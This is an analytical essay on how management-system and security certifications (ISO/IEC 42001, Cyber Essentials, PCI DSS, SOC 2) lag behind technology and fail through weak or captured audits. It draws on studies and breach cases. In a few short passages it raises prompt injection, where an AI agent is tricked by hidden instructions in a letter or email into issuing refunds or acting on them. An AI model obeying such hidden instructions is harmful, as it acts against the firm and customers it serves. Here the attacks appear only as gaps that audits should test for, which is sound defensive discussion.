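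The clause ought to work that way. A firm that moved its data to the cloud in 2014 had to consider the risks then, eight years before the list had a control on cloud services. But another firm could have made the same move, compared its controls with the 2013 list, found nothing missing and kept its certificate with weaker protection. IAF concedes that the comparison might not reveal a control that a firm has overlooked. Both firms would have completed the required comparison, and their certificates would have looked the same.

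The 2022 edition also added clause 6.3, which requires a firm to carry out changes to its management system in a planned manner. New technology seems unlikely to make this clause obsolete, but compliance with it is weak evidence that a firm's plans are good.

ISO/IEC 42001 consists mainly of such clauses. Its few technical details are in the guidance, and some are already out of date. Annex B offers the F1 score as an example, which suits a model that sorts things into categories, such as genuine and fraudulent claims, but is little help to a firm whose AI system writes programs or operates other software. The guidance on security threats doesn't mention attacks that use hidden instructions. A reader in 2026 can spot these gaps in a few minutes, but can't check in the same way whether the clause that requires a firm to repeat its risk assessment at planned intervals is out of date.

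Suppose a firm reviews the risks of its customer-service AI every January with a checklist that it wrote in 2024. By January 2027 the system can issue refunds, and other firms routinely test whether a customer could trick it into issuing one, but this firm's checklist doesn't include that test. The firm still has a signed and dated review for each year, so an auditor who checks only that the reviews were done will find nothing wrong.

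A better auditor would object only if they knew what other firms do, because the clause does not contain that information. If the firm's staff and its auditors fall behind, the result may be an audit gap, whereas an outdated technical clause would have left a criteria gap.

The five-year review is unlikely to reveal this problem. ISO 13485 and ISO 9001 are both largely process standards. The 2015 edition of ISO 9001 also passed a review unchanged, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *ISO 9001 gets a quality check*. A committee can reasonably conclude that firms should still audit themselves and correct their mistakes, but a buyer can learn very little from its decision to confirm the text about whether a certified firm's methods are up to date.

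### Is it useful for standards to be slow?

Defenders of slow standards argue that the delay filters out fads. In 2016, for example, NIST began looking for algorithms that could withstand quantum computers. One candidate, SIKE, survived several rounds of public scrutiny before two researchers in Belgium broke it in 2022, in about an hour on a single processor core. If NIST had chosen two years earlier, SIKE might have ended up in products all over the world.

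The delay also allows time for agreement. ISO requires two-thirds of a committee's participating members to vote in favour, as well as 75% approval in the overall vote. Buyers and regulators in many countries are more likely to accept a text that meets both thresholds, and their acceptance spares suppliers a separate audit for each market. Accreditation bodies also need the transition period to assess certifiers against the new edition, which they must do before the certifiers can move their clients to it.

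These are good reasons for caution about requiring a technique, but they are much weaker when the committee only wants to add a danger to the list that firms should consider. Replacing a bad algorithm that everyone had to adopt takes years, whereas each firm needs only an hour or so to decide that an unimportant threat does not apply to it. A list of threats could therefore change much faster than the rest of a standard without letting in many harmful fads.

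NIST already separates the two kinds of text to some extent. It changed its rules on individual algorithms repeatedly between 2020 and 2024, while thousands of products still relied on certificates issued under the general requirements of 2001. NIST could do this because it maintains the rules alone, whereas ISO needs its members' votes. A committee using ISO's nine-month path could still update an annex several times within the eleven years of the slow case.

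The argument about fads also applies to only part of the delay. By the time ISO published the new security controls in 2022, its members had finished discussing and voting on them. The next three years gave firms and certifiers time to adapt but did not improve the list.

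## Why certify a process, and does doing so change what firms do?

Management-system standards consist mostly of clauses that require a firm to review its risks, even though these are harder to check than clauses that name an algorithm. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, explain when it makes sense to regulate this way. They wrote about governments, which can make planning compulsory, but most of their reasoning also applies to customers who insist on a certificate.

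A regulator can intervene at three points in a firm's work. It can prescribe equipment or methods, such as a particular filter on a chimney. It can limit the results, such as how much soot leaves the chimney, and let the firm decide how to comply. Or it can require the firm to plan, which means looking for hazards, choosing measures against them, keeping records and correcting what goes wrong. Coglianese and Lazer call the third approach management-based regulation. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 take this approach.

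American meat inspection shows why a regulator might focus on a firm's process. Inspectors from the Department of Agriculture traditionally looked at and smelled carcasses, which does not reveal bacteria. Laboratory tests do, but meat sometimes has to leave the plant before the results arrive. A single prescribed method would not suit every plant either, because making meat-topped pizza has little in common with grinding beef. In 1996 the department therefore told each plant to find the points in its production where it could prevent contamination, set its own limit for each, monitor those points, and act when a reading exceeded the limit.

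### Five premises

The case for regulating management depends on five premises:

1. Firms differ from one another, or their technology changes over time, so no single method suits them all.
2. Outsiders cannot measure the harmful results cheaply.
3. Firms understand their own risks better than the regulator does.
4. Firms will plan properly and carry out their plans, either from self-interest or because someone makes them.
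5. Someone outside the firm can tell a good plan from a bad one.

When technology changes quickly, a prescribed method goes out of date sooner, which strengthens the case against prescribing a single method. Rapid change has a mixed effect on measurement. A tester can count how often an AI model obeys an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter, so a regulator could set a limit on how often this happens. Measuring how much harm an insurer's AI service does to its claimants over a year is much harder.

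Firms are less certain to know more than regulators when the technology is new. Coglianese and Lazer attribute this advantage to everyday experience, which teaches a firm the weak points of its staff and equipment and lets it foresee problems that an inspector would miss. A firm that replaced its AI model last month has little such experience with the new one. If it bought the model, the supplier knows more than the firm about how it was made. The firm may still know more than the regulator, but both may know too little.

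Outsiders' ability to recognise a good plan suffers most. Coglianese and Lazer concede that the conditions that rule out other kinds of regulation also make it hard for a government to decide what good management is. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors at every meat and poultry plant. Congress's audit office found in 2002 that they could check whether a plant followed its plan but lacked the expertise to assess the plan itself. Officials in the two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. Coglianese and Lazer warn that a plant that changed its process might then wait years for a review of its new plan.

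### Why a firm might prefer not to look

Whether firms plan properly depends on what they expect to find. Coglianese and Lazer model this as two decisions. The firm first decides whether to pay the cost of planning, C. If it plans, it learns M, its net gain from carrying out the plan, and then decides whether to carry it out. Without enforcement, the firm plans when the expected value of M is greater than C, and carries out the plan when M turns out to be positive.

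Suppose planning has a 10% chance of revealing a change that would save the firm $1 million, and otherwise reveals nothing useful. The expected gain is $100,000, so the firm plans if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance of discovering a hazard to the public that would cost the firm $2 million to remove, and that the regulator would force the firm to remove it:

expected gain = 0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

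The firm is now better off not looking for risks. A firm with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a similar incentive, because it must treat any risk it finds that exceeds its criteria. The standard requires a risk assessment, but the firm can do a superficial one. This is why Coglianese and Lazer conclude that a regulator will usually have to enforce both planning and implementation, and must be able to see how the firm reached its plan.

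Some firms act on a plan without being forced to. A Massachusetts law requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to follow the plan. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. The state reported that its firms used 41% less toxic chemical in 1999 than in 1990, and released 87% less. However, releases also fell faster than the national average in many other New England states without a comparable law, so the law may explain only part of these reductions.

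The results from meat and poultry plants are also mixed. When the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth in 2000 and 2001, it found significant violations in 44. Forty-two plants had not fully analysed their hazards, as the model predicts for firms with little to gain from looking for them. Yet salmonella became 10 to 60% less common than before the rule, depending on the type of meat. The reviews covered less than 1% of plants, and the salmonella figures have no control group, so neither result is conclusive. Together they suggest that food safety can improve even when plants' plans are poor.

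### Empty policies and useless ones

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's own controls instead of its work. Organisations respond by producing whatever an auditor can check, such as written procedures, signatures and minutes. Such audits, which Power called "rituals of verification", reassure outsiders whether or not the work has improved.

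His criticism covers two different failures, which Bromley and Powell (2012) separate in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*. Organisation theorists use "decoupling" for a gap between what an organisation adopts formally and what it does. The familiar form is a gap between policy and practice, as when a firm's rules require staff to test each AI system before release and nobody does. Bromley and Powell draw attention to a gap between means and ends, in which staff follow the policy faithfully but it does not achieve its purpose. For example, they might run every required test, although none covers the ways in which the current system fails.

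Neither gap has to be deliberate. For *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) conducted 359 interviews inside and outside 17 multinational companies. They found that even among firms under identical pressure, practice diverged from policy in different ways and for different reasons. Where a firm did not coordinate its response centrally, the gap could be intentional or could arise unintentionally from what local staff did.

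An auditor who finds that staff ignore a policy can simply record a nonconformity. A useless policy is harder to detect, and is more likely when standards lag behind the technology, because tests that worked when the firm adopted them can stop working without anyone breaking a rule.

### What happened to firms with older certificates

Studies of older standards give some idea of how often certification changes anything, although *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) described empirical studies of such methods as relatively few. One of the larger studies since then, *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010), analysed nearly 1,000 Californian companies, matching those that adopted the ISO 9001 quality standard with similar ones that did not. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Among the survivors, adopters' sales, employment, payrolls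 and average pay grew faster.

These results do not show that the adopters made better products. Some customers buy only from certified firms, so sales could grow even if production stayed the same. Firms that expect to expand may also be more likely to seek certification, and matching can only account for differences that researchers can observe. Injuries are more direct evidence of how a firm runs its work, and Levine and Toffel found only a slight fall in adopters' injury rates and no fall in their total injury costs.

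Researchers can use pollution data to study the effects of ISO 14001, the environmental standard. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 American facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than the others did. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for each facility's past emissions and legal compliance, and for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to seek certification.

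An average can hide large differences between certified firms. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann surveyed certified facilities about how thoroughly they had implemented ISO 14001. They found that the thorough ones had better environmental performance than those that had implemented it poorly. All of them held the same certificate, so a customer could not have used it to tell the two groups apart.

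This evidence links certification to these standards with some real improvement, mainly in firms that take the work seriously. It is of little help in judging what happens when standards lag behind the technology. A factory manager who followed ISO 14001 in 2000 knew which pollutants to look for and had methods for measuring them. A firm reviewing the risks of a new AI model may not know which risks to look for or how to measure them.

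### When a certificate separates good firms from bad

A certificate can be useful to a buyer even if the process of getting it improves nothing. Economists call it a signal if careful firms find it worth obtaining and careless ones do not. Suppose a buyer can't see which of two software firms is careful. If the certificate would bring either firm the same extra profit, it separates them only when:

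cost to the careful firm < extra profit < cost to the careless firm

Certification costs the careful firm less because it already does most of what the standard requires. In the invented figures below, the quality of the audit determines how much the careless firm must spend to pass.

| Situation | Careful firm | Careless firm | Who gets certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough audit | Gains $100,000, pays $40,000 | Gains $100,000, pays $150,000 | Only the careful firm |
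| Superficial audit | Gains $100,000, pays $40,000 | Gains $100,000, pays $60,000 | Both |
| Superficial audit, and buyers already trust the careful firm | Gains $30,000, pays $40,000 | Gains $100,000, pays $60,000 | Only the careless firm |

With a superficial audit, the careless firm can pass by buying a set of ready-made policies, and the certificate no longer distinguishes the two firms. Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software, has been accused of shortcuts of this general kind. In the last row, the careful firm has a good reputation and does not need the certificate, so the buyer would do better to avoid certified firms. This should not last if buyers notice, because the certificate would then stop bringing in business.

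In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, the economist Benjamin Edelman compared websites that had a seal from TRUSTe with websites that did not. TRUSTe was then the best-known issuer of seals meant to reassure visitors about how a site handled their personal data. Sites with its seal were more than twice as likely as sites without it to be untrustworthy, for example because they sent spam or distributed unwanted software. Sites with a seal from BBBOnline, a competitor with somewhat stricter requirements, were slightly safer than other sites.

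Edelman's comparison does not mean that the seal made any site worse. TRUSTe did little to verify applicants, so dubious sites could get the seal easily, and they had more to gain than other sites from looking respectable. The measure of safety also covered more than the privacy promises behind the seal, so some visitors who felt misled had inferred more than TRUSTe had attested.

An outdated certificate may still be useful as a signal. If careful firms can satisfy an old list of security controls more easily than careless ones, holding the certificate remains some evidence of care, even where the controls no longer help much. That evidence probably weakens with time, because the longer a standard stays the same, the more consultants and software companies can sell ready-made ways to meet it, and the less a careless firm has to spend to get certified.

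### Who chooses the auditor?

The careless firm's costs depend on auditors being willing to refuse a certificate, but most auditors work for the firm they are judging. The Cambridge security researchers Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria discussed the consequences in *Certification and Evaluation* (2009). Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory. The vendor therefore has a reason to look for the laboratory that will cause it the least trouble, and strict laboratories risk losing business to lenient ones. The vendor's customers bear most of the losses from a missed flaw.

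Coglianese and Lazer expect private auditors to be at least slightly more lenient than government inspectors for the same reason. A regulator that relies on auditors has to find out whether the firm complied and, if it did not, whether the auditor should have noticed. Other weaknesses, such as announced visits, make this worse. The French manufacturer PIP knew when auditors were coming and hid the industrial silicone in its breast implants from them.

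An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat measured how much these incentives matter. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly audit to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure its emissions. As formal safeguards, auditors needed a new licence every two years and could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one for a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently writing down figures without measuring anything.

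Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to change the rules for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, for two years. Those plants got:

- an auditor whom the researchers had picked at random
- a flat fee of 45,000 rupees for the auditor, from a central pool
- back-checks, in which engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning
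- in the second year, a bonus for auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks

The other plants kept the old system. Near the end, the researchers also sent engineers to a sample of these plants to compare the auditors' reports with the plants' actual emissions.

### What the Gujarat auditors reported

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulates, the fine dust from their boilers. They reported 73% of readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors reported about 85% of readings as within the limits, compared with 56% in the back-checks, so 29% of the readings were false reports of compliance.

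The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditing firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so better auditors joining the scheme can't explain the whole result. False reporting did not stop completely. Under the new rules, 39% of particulate readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

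About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the researchers' network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also be chance.

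The board's penalties explain why pollution fell much more clearly than compliance rose. The board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore made the dirtiest plants clean up, while plants slightly over the limit had little reason to spend money. Companies that hold certificates might respond similarly, improving only until an accurate report would no longer lead customers or regulators to punish them.

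Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not introduced it at random. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor chosen at random could still take a bribe if nobody checked the readings, and an auditor whose readings were checked would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if plants did the hiring. Two years may also have been too short for auditors and the engineers who checked them to start colluding.

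Gujarat adopted only part of the package. In 2015, the board began using software to assign auditors at random and set fixed fees. By 2019, the board had still not introduced repeat measurements at the plants, and its own officials checked the reports instead, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from one of the study's funders. Nobody has shown that random assignment and fixed fees alone would have the same effect as the full package.

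### What honest auditors would still miss

Certifiers could borrow much of this design. An accreditation body could assign auditors from a common pool, pay them from clients' fees, and send a second team to repeat some of the work. A team that drew its own sample of software releases might notice missing approvals that the first auditor overlooked or chose to ignore. These changes would reduce audit gaps and make it harder for careless firms to get a certificate, so holding one would again be evidence of care.

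A second audit team would be less useful where the requirements are out of date. In Gujarat, engineers could repeat a measurement and compare it with a legal limit. When two honest teams audit a management system, both can confirm that the firm reviewed its risks on time. But if neither the standard nor the firm's own criteria cover a new danger, the teams may have no nonconformity to record.

Numerical limits do not solve this problem either. Suppose a dye works in Surat, one of the two cities in the experiment, switched to a chemical for which the board had no limit. An honest auditor would report that the plant complied, and the engineers would confirm it, because they measure the same pollutants. The auditor might mention the chemical in the recommendations that every report contains, but the plant could ignore the advice until the board set a limit.

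## Do security certificates go with fewer breaches?

A company that asks its suppliers for a security certificate mainly wants to know whether certified suppliers are less likely to lose its data. A researcher could find out by comparing how often certified firms and similar uncertified firms suffer breaches. But breaches are hard to count, because some firms never notice them and others don't disclose them. Most research on security certificates has therefore measured something else, such as share prices, insurance claims or flaws in websites.

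### ISO/IEC 27001 and the largest breaches

Researchers have studied ISO/IEC 27001 largely for its effect on business. An event study examined how companies' share prices reacted to 111 certification announcements. The management researcher Matteo Podrecca and his colleagues used several methods to study how certified firms performed. Investors may welcome a certificate because it wins contracts, so a rise in the share price would not be evidence of fewer breaches.

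The certification trade has made a more direct claim, that no certified firm was among those with the largest breaches of 2014 and 2015. Even if this is true, it is weak evidence without the number of large firms that held a certificate. Suppose that a share p of them did, and that certification made no difference to security. The chance of finding no certified firm in a list of twenty breached ones would be:

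chance = (1 − p)^20

| Share of large firms certified | Chance that none of the twenty is certified |
|---|---|
| 1% | 82% |
| 5% | 36% |
| 10% | 12% |
| 20% | 1% |

The absence of certified firms from the list of breached firms would be unsurprising if few large firms held certificates. It would be stronger evidence if certificates were common, but the reason could still be that careful firms are more likely to seek certification. The comparison also depends on whether a firm counts as certified when its certificate covers a single data centre.

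One small survey result suggests that an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate doesn't guarantee basic protection. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), written for the British government, includes 53 organisations that had the ISO certificate but not the government's Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% said they met only some of the technical controls that Cyber Essentials requires. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. These organisations may still have complied with the ISO standard, since it lets them leave out controls that they can justify not needing.

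### Cyber Essentials and insurance claims

Cyber Essentials, which the British government launched in 2014, leaves firms much less choice. It requires five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, limits on user access, malware protection, and prompt security updates. The certificate lasts one year, and the scheme's operators review the controls every 12 months, so the controls lag behind the technology for less time than an ISO standard does. At the basic level, an assessor reviews the organisation's answers to a questionnaire. At the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of its systems. About 31,300 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, including 9,905 at the higher level.

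The strongest evidence that certified organisations have fewer incidents comes from insurers. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps run the Cyber Essentials scheme, reported that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than others with the same insurance policy. By October 2024 the figure had risen. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on* reproduces a speech in which a minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim, and that the government could "now prove" that the scheme improves security.

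The difference between these two figures is larger than it looks. If a group of uncertified organisations made 100 claims, a certified group of the same size would make 20 based on the first figure and 8 based on the second. Without knowing how many claims each figure is based on, a reader can't tell whether the difference comes from an improvement in the scheme, a change in method or chance.

Neither figure proves that certification prevents claims. In the invented example below, certification has no effect. Each year 1% of careful firms and 10% of careless firms make a claim, whether or not they are certified, but careful firms are more likely to get a certificate.

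| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Total claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 certified firms | 9,500, with 95 claims | 500, with 50 claims | 145 |
| 10,000 uncertified firms | 3,000, with 30 claims | 7,000, with 700 claims | 730 |

The certified firms make 80% fewer claims, as in the real data. This example works only if the two groups differ greatly, which is possible when so few organisations take part. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that fewer than 1% of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in early 2024.

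Comparing holders of the same policy removes differences in insurance cover, but not in size, industry or how careful they are. Some of these differences could hide a benefit of certification. For example, about 31% of large British companies had a certificate, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than ten staff, and large companies may attract more attacks. Claims are also an imperfect measure of breaches, since a firm can't claim for an intrusion it never discovers.

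The government could get better evidence by offering free certification to a random half of the firms that apply for help and comparing claims between the two groups. If 1% of firms normally claimed each year and certification halved that rate, the trial would need roughly 4,700 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The scheme issued more than 3,500 certificates a month in early 2024, so a trial of that size is feasible.

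### What the government's evaluation measured

Pye Tait Consulting's evaluation surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It did not use breaches as its measure because attacks may be rare and firms may not admit to them. Of the current and former holders, 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident of being protected.

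Confidence was a poor measure of security. Organisations that had never been through the scheme reported similarly high confidence, which the evaluation attributes to probable overconfidence. They also rated their concern about a successful attack at only 3.7 out of 10, compared with 5.8 among certificate holders. Certification may have made holders more aware of the risk, as some said in interviews, or worried organisations may have been more likely to apply.

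The minister also said that organisations which require certificates from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. The evaluation, published on the day of the speech, offers little support for this. Only 8% of certificate holders had noticed fewer incidents since they began using the scheme to manage suppliers, and 57% found it too difficult to judge.

### How many flaws do the five controls stop?

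There is better evidence that the controls themselves work. *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, a study by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, used a random sample of 200 of the 10,488 vulnerabilities that a public database had recorded over the two years before 2015. The researchers examined four small and medium-sized businesses: a finance firm, a scientific services firm, a web developer and a hotel. They reviewed networks and configurations and interviewed staff, but did not attack the systems because that might have disrupted the firms' work. Two researchers independently judged whether each vulnerability applied and whether the five controls would stop it.

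Of the vulnerabilities, 137 affected at least one firm. The controls would fully mitigate 95 of them, or 69%, and partly mitigate another 40. They would not mitigate the other two, which involved hardware or software that nobody could repair. In 38 of the 40 partly mitigated cases, the firm would have to wait for a supplier to release a security update.

The government's evaluation gives a higher figure, saying that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities reachable from the internet. It cites *Cyber Security Controls Effectiveness* (Such, Vidler and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report on the same project. The 99% appears to include partly mitigated vulnerabilities, since 135 out of 137 is 98.5%. A buyer who sees it might not realise that protection was incomplete for more than a quarter of the vulnerabilities.

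Such and colleagues also assumed that firms would apply the controls almost perfectly, installing each update correctly as soon as it came out. Certified firms may not manage this. The study covered only remote attacks with widely available tools, not dishonest employees, phishing or attackers who pick a particular victim. It supports the choice of controls, at least against the threats of a decade ago, but it didn't test whether certified firms had them in place.

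*Mind the security gap*, a 2023 thesis, is much more critical on that point. It notes that attackers had compromised well-known British organisations that held a certificate at the time. The thesis drew on a survey of large organisations, an interview with a former assessor and a review of every relevant question and test in the scheme, and concluded that customers could not rely on either level of the scheme as independent assurance. It did not settle whether the controls address modern low-skill attacks, so its criticism mainly concerns scope and audit gaps.

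Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, reconstructed 45 breaches step by step to find the points where controls could have protected the victims. This is a good way to look for gaps in the criteria, because an attack path with no such point would mean that the scheme lacks a control. The method can't give a breach rate, since every organisation in the sample had been breached.

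### A shop with 35 flaws

Shops that take payment cards have to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, or PCI DSS. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands set up a council to maintain it, and a shop's bank requires proof of compliance. Only the larger shops need an on-site audit. The rest fill in a questionnaire about their own security and have an outside company scan their website every three months.

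Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, tested how strict the scans are by building an online shop, BuggyCart, with 35 deliberate flaws. The shop had customer accounts, a basket and a checkout, but no real customers or payments. Six of the flaws concerned how the shop stored passwords and card details, which nobody can check remotely. A scanner could in principle detect the other 29 from outside, and under the council's rules a shop must fix 26 of those before it can pass.

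The researchers then used six scanning services as an ordinary customer would. Four were on the council's approved list, though two of these shared scanning technology. For each service, they ran a first scan with every flaw in place, fixed only the flaws the service required them to fix, and rescanned until the shop passed. The table gives the results for the 29 flaws detectable from outside.

| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws found in the first scan | Flaws left when the shop passed |
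|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six services passed a shop that still had serious flaws. None noticed that customers' login details travelled over an unencrypted connection, or found the two places where an attacker could type database commands into a login form (SQL injection). The services sent between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests each, but such flaws are hard to find from outside. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better, with only one finding one of the two SQL injection flaws.

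Technical difficulty did not explain all of the services' failures. Every service detected that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 made the researchers fix it. The others listed it as a minor matter and passed the shop. A higher price did not mean a stricter service. Scanner 1 cost $2,995 a year, and Scanner 4 offered the same underlying scan for $495.

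Even the strictest service, Scanner 2, also raised false alarms. It flagged the shop's currency selector as a security flaw, and the researchers had to change harmless code before the shop could pass.

### How real shops compared

The researchers next checked 1,203 live websites that accepted card payments. They couldn't attack other people's sites, so they wrote a less intrusive tool that ran 17 of the 29 checks with very few requests. In May 2019, the tool found at least one violation on 94% of the sites. On 1,031 sites (86%), it found at least one violation that should have prevented the site from passing, and 43% had two or more.

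| Violation | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No check that scripts from other websites are unaltered | 760 | 63% |
| Missing security settings in the site's responses | 276 | 23% |
| Sensitive information sent without encryption | 169 | 14% |
| Outdated remote-access software with known flaws | 112 | 9% |
| Database port open to the internet | 59 | 5% |

The 86% covers sites whose certificates Rahaman and colleagues did not see, so it is not the share of certified shops that break the rules. They assumed that most of the sites had passed a scan, because banks demand it, but some banks may not have asked. Other sites may have passed with a lenient scanner or changed since. The figure also depends heavily on the first row of the table, the missing script check. That flaw lets an attacker steal card details only if the attacker can also tamper with the other website, whereas anyone can try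 an open database port.

The experiment with BuggyCart is stronger evidence, since the researchers knew exactly what was wrong with the shop and watched each service pass it. This was clearly an audit gap, because PCI DSS already prohibited the planted flaws, so a newer edition would not have helped. The researchers did not test whether the standard also omitted important dangers.

The questionnaire is unlikely to catch what the scanners miss. Its longest version for merchants has 340 questions, of which a scanner could verify only 31. For the rest, the bank depends on the shop's honesty and competence. When the researchers shared their results, the council said it was trying to stop scanning companies from gaming its approval tests and that it removes or warns companies after customers complain.

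None of this evidence shows how often compliant shops are breached. An attacker can take years to find a serious flaw, and a site with no violations can still lose customer data through an employee.

### Certified firms that lost data

In 2013 thieves stole the details of 40 million payment cards from Target, an American retailer that had passed its PCI DSS assessment about two months earlier, in September. They got in with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor and moved through the internal network to the tills. PCI DSS covers any system connected to the one that handles card data, so it applied to that route. If the weakness already existed in September, the assessor missed it, which is an audit gap. If Target introduced it later, it was a change gap. A customer who took the assessment to mean that thieves could not reach the tills would have misread it, which is a reading gap.

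Heartland Payment Systems, a card payment processor, had also passed an assessment before thieves stole the details of more than 100 million cards in 2008. They began by exploiting an SQL injection flaw, the same kind that every scanner missed in BuggyCart about ten years later. PCI DSS required protection against SQL injection at the time, so the most likely explanation is an audit gap, or a scope gap if the assessor looked only at the payment network and the thieves entered through another part of the company.

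Visa disagreed. After the theft it removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies, and one of its executives said that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant at the time of its breach. That may be true, but an investigator who knows how the thieves got in can nearly always find a requirement that the company broke. If every breach leads to a finding of non-compliance, compliant companies will have a perfect record whether or not the standard prevents breaches. Buyers have to decide before anyone investigates, so the useful figure for them is how often companies suffer a breach after passing an assessment.

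An outdated standard is not the obvious cause of either breach. But two famous breaches are not a representative sample, and investigators may find it easier to notice that a rule was broken than that a rule was missing.

### The allegations against Delve

The compliance-software start-up Delve prepares companies for audits such as SOC 2 examinations. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver accused the start-up of producing fake evidence and of writing conclusions for auditors who then approved them without doing the work (*Delve*, 2026). The writer is a former client, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

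The accusations rest partly on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, an account on a compliance vendor's website, 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports (99.8%) allegedly followed the same template. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes allegations that some reports contained the auditor's conclusions before the observation period had ended, and rated controls as effective although evidence was missing, for example on who had access to the systems.

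Delve denies wrongdoing. It says that it doesn't issue the reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions, and that what critics call pre-filled evidence was standard templates. In a video on 3 April, its founders called the posts "a coordinated smear campaign" by a malicious attacker and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with screenshots and data taken out of context.

Similar wording is weak evidence by itself. SOC 2 reports all address the same criteria, and any firm that prepares hundreds of them will reuse text, especially in drafts. The claim about timing is much more serious, because nobody can know whether controls worked throughout a period before the period is over. An investigator would need the dated final reports and the auditors' dated working papers to settle the matter.

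If the allegations are true, this was a large-scale audit gap that a customer could not have detected from a single report, since each report might look normal until someone compared it with the others. If Delve's account is right, the reports' reliability depends on how carefully the independent auditors checked what the software gave them.

Delve faced consequences before there was any finding against it. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, which one of the founders described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* names three clients that announced they were moving to competitors. A lawsuit over a data breach at Mercor, which hires people to help train AI models, also names Delve as a defendant, along with a software company whose compliance Delve had handled. A complaint is only one side's account, and a breach at a client would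 not prove that the client's report was false.

The accounting profession has responded to the wider problem of SOC 2 quality with new guidance for peer reviewers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) requires firms to have their work reviewed by other accountants, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* links the new guidance to the growing number of SOC 2 engagements. Peer reviewers can look at the working papers, so they could notice tests that never took place. But like any auditor, they check only a sample, and they usually do so long after customers have relied on the reports.

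### SOC 2 criteria and AI

An honest SOC 2 report still depends on criteria that the AICPA issued in 2017, a year before OpenAI released its first GPT model, and none of them is specific to AI. In 2022 the AICPA revised its suggestions for applying the criteria, called "points of focus", but left the criteria unchanged.

Several of the criteria still apply to AI. One requires a company to identify changes that could significantly affect its controls, and another requires it to authorise, test and approve changes to its software and data. A company that gives an AI agent access to customers' records therefore has to treat this like any other change. But the criteria don't require it to test whether the agent would obey instructions hidden in an email, and the accountant will normally test only the controls the company has chosen.

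Here a Type II report is more useful than an ISO certificate. A customer worried about the agent can look in the report for a control that limits what the agent may do, and see how the accountant tested it. If the report mentions only passwords, backups and staff training, the customer can ask the supplier what limits the agent.

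## What does a security product's certificate cover after an update?

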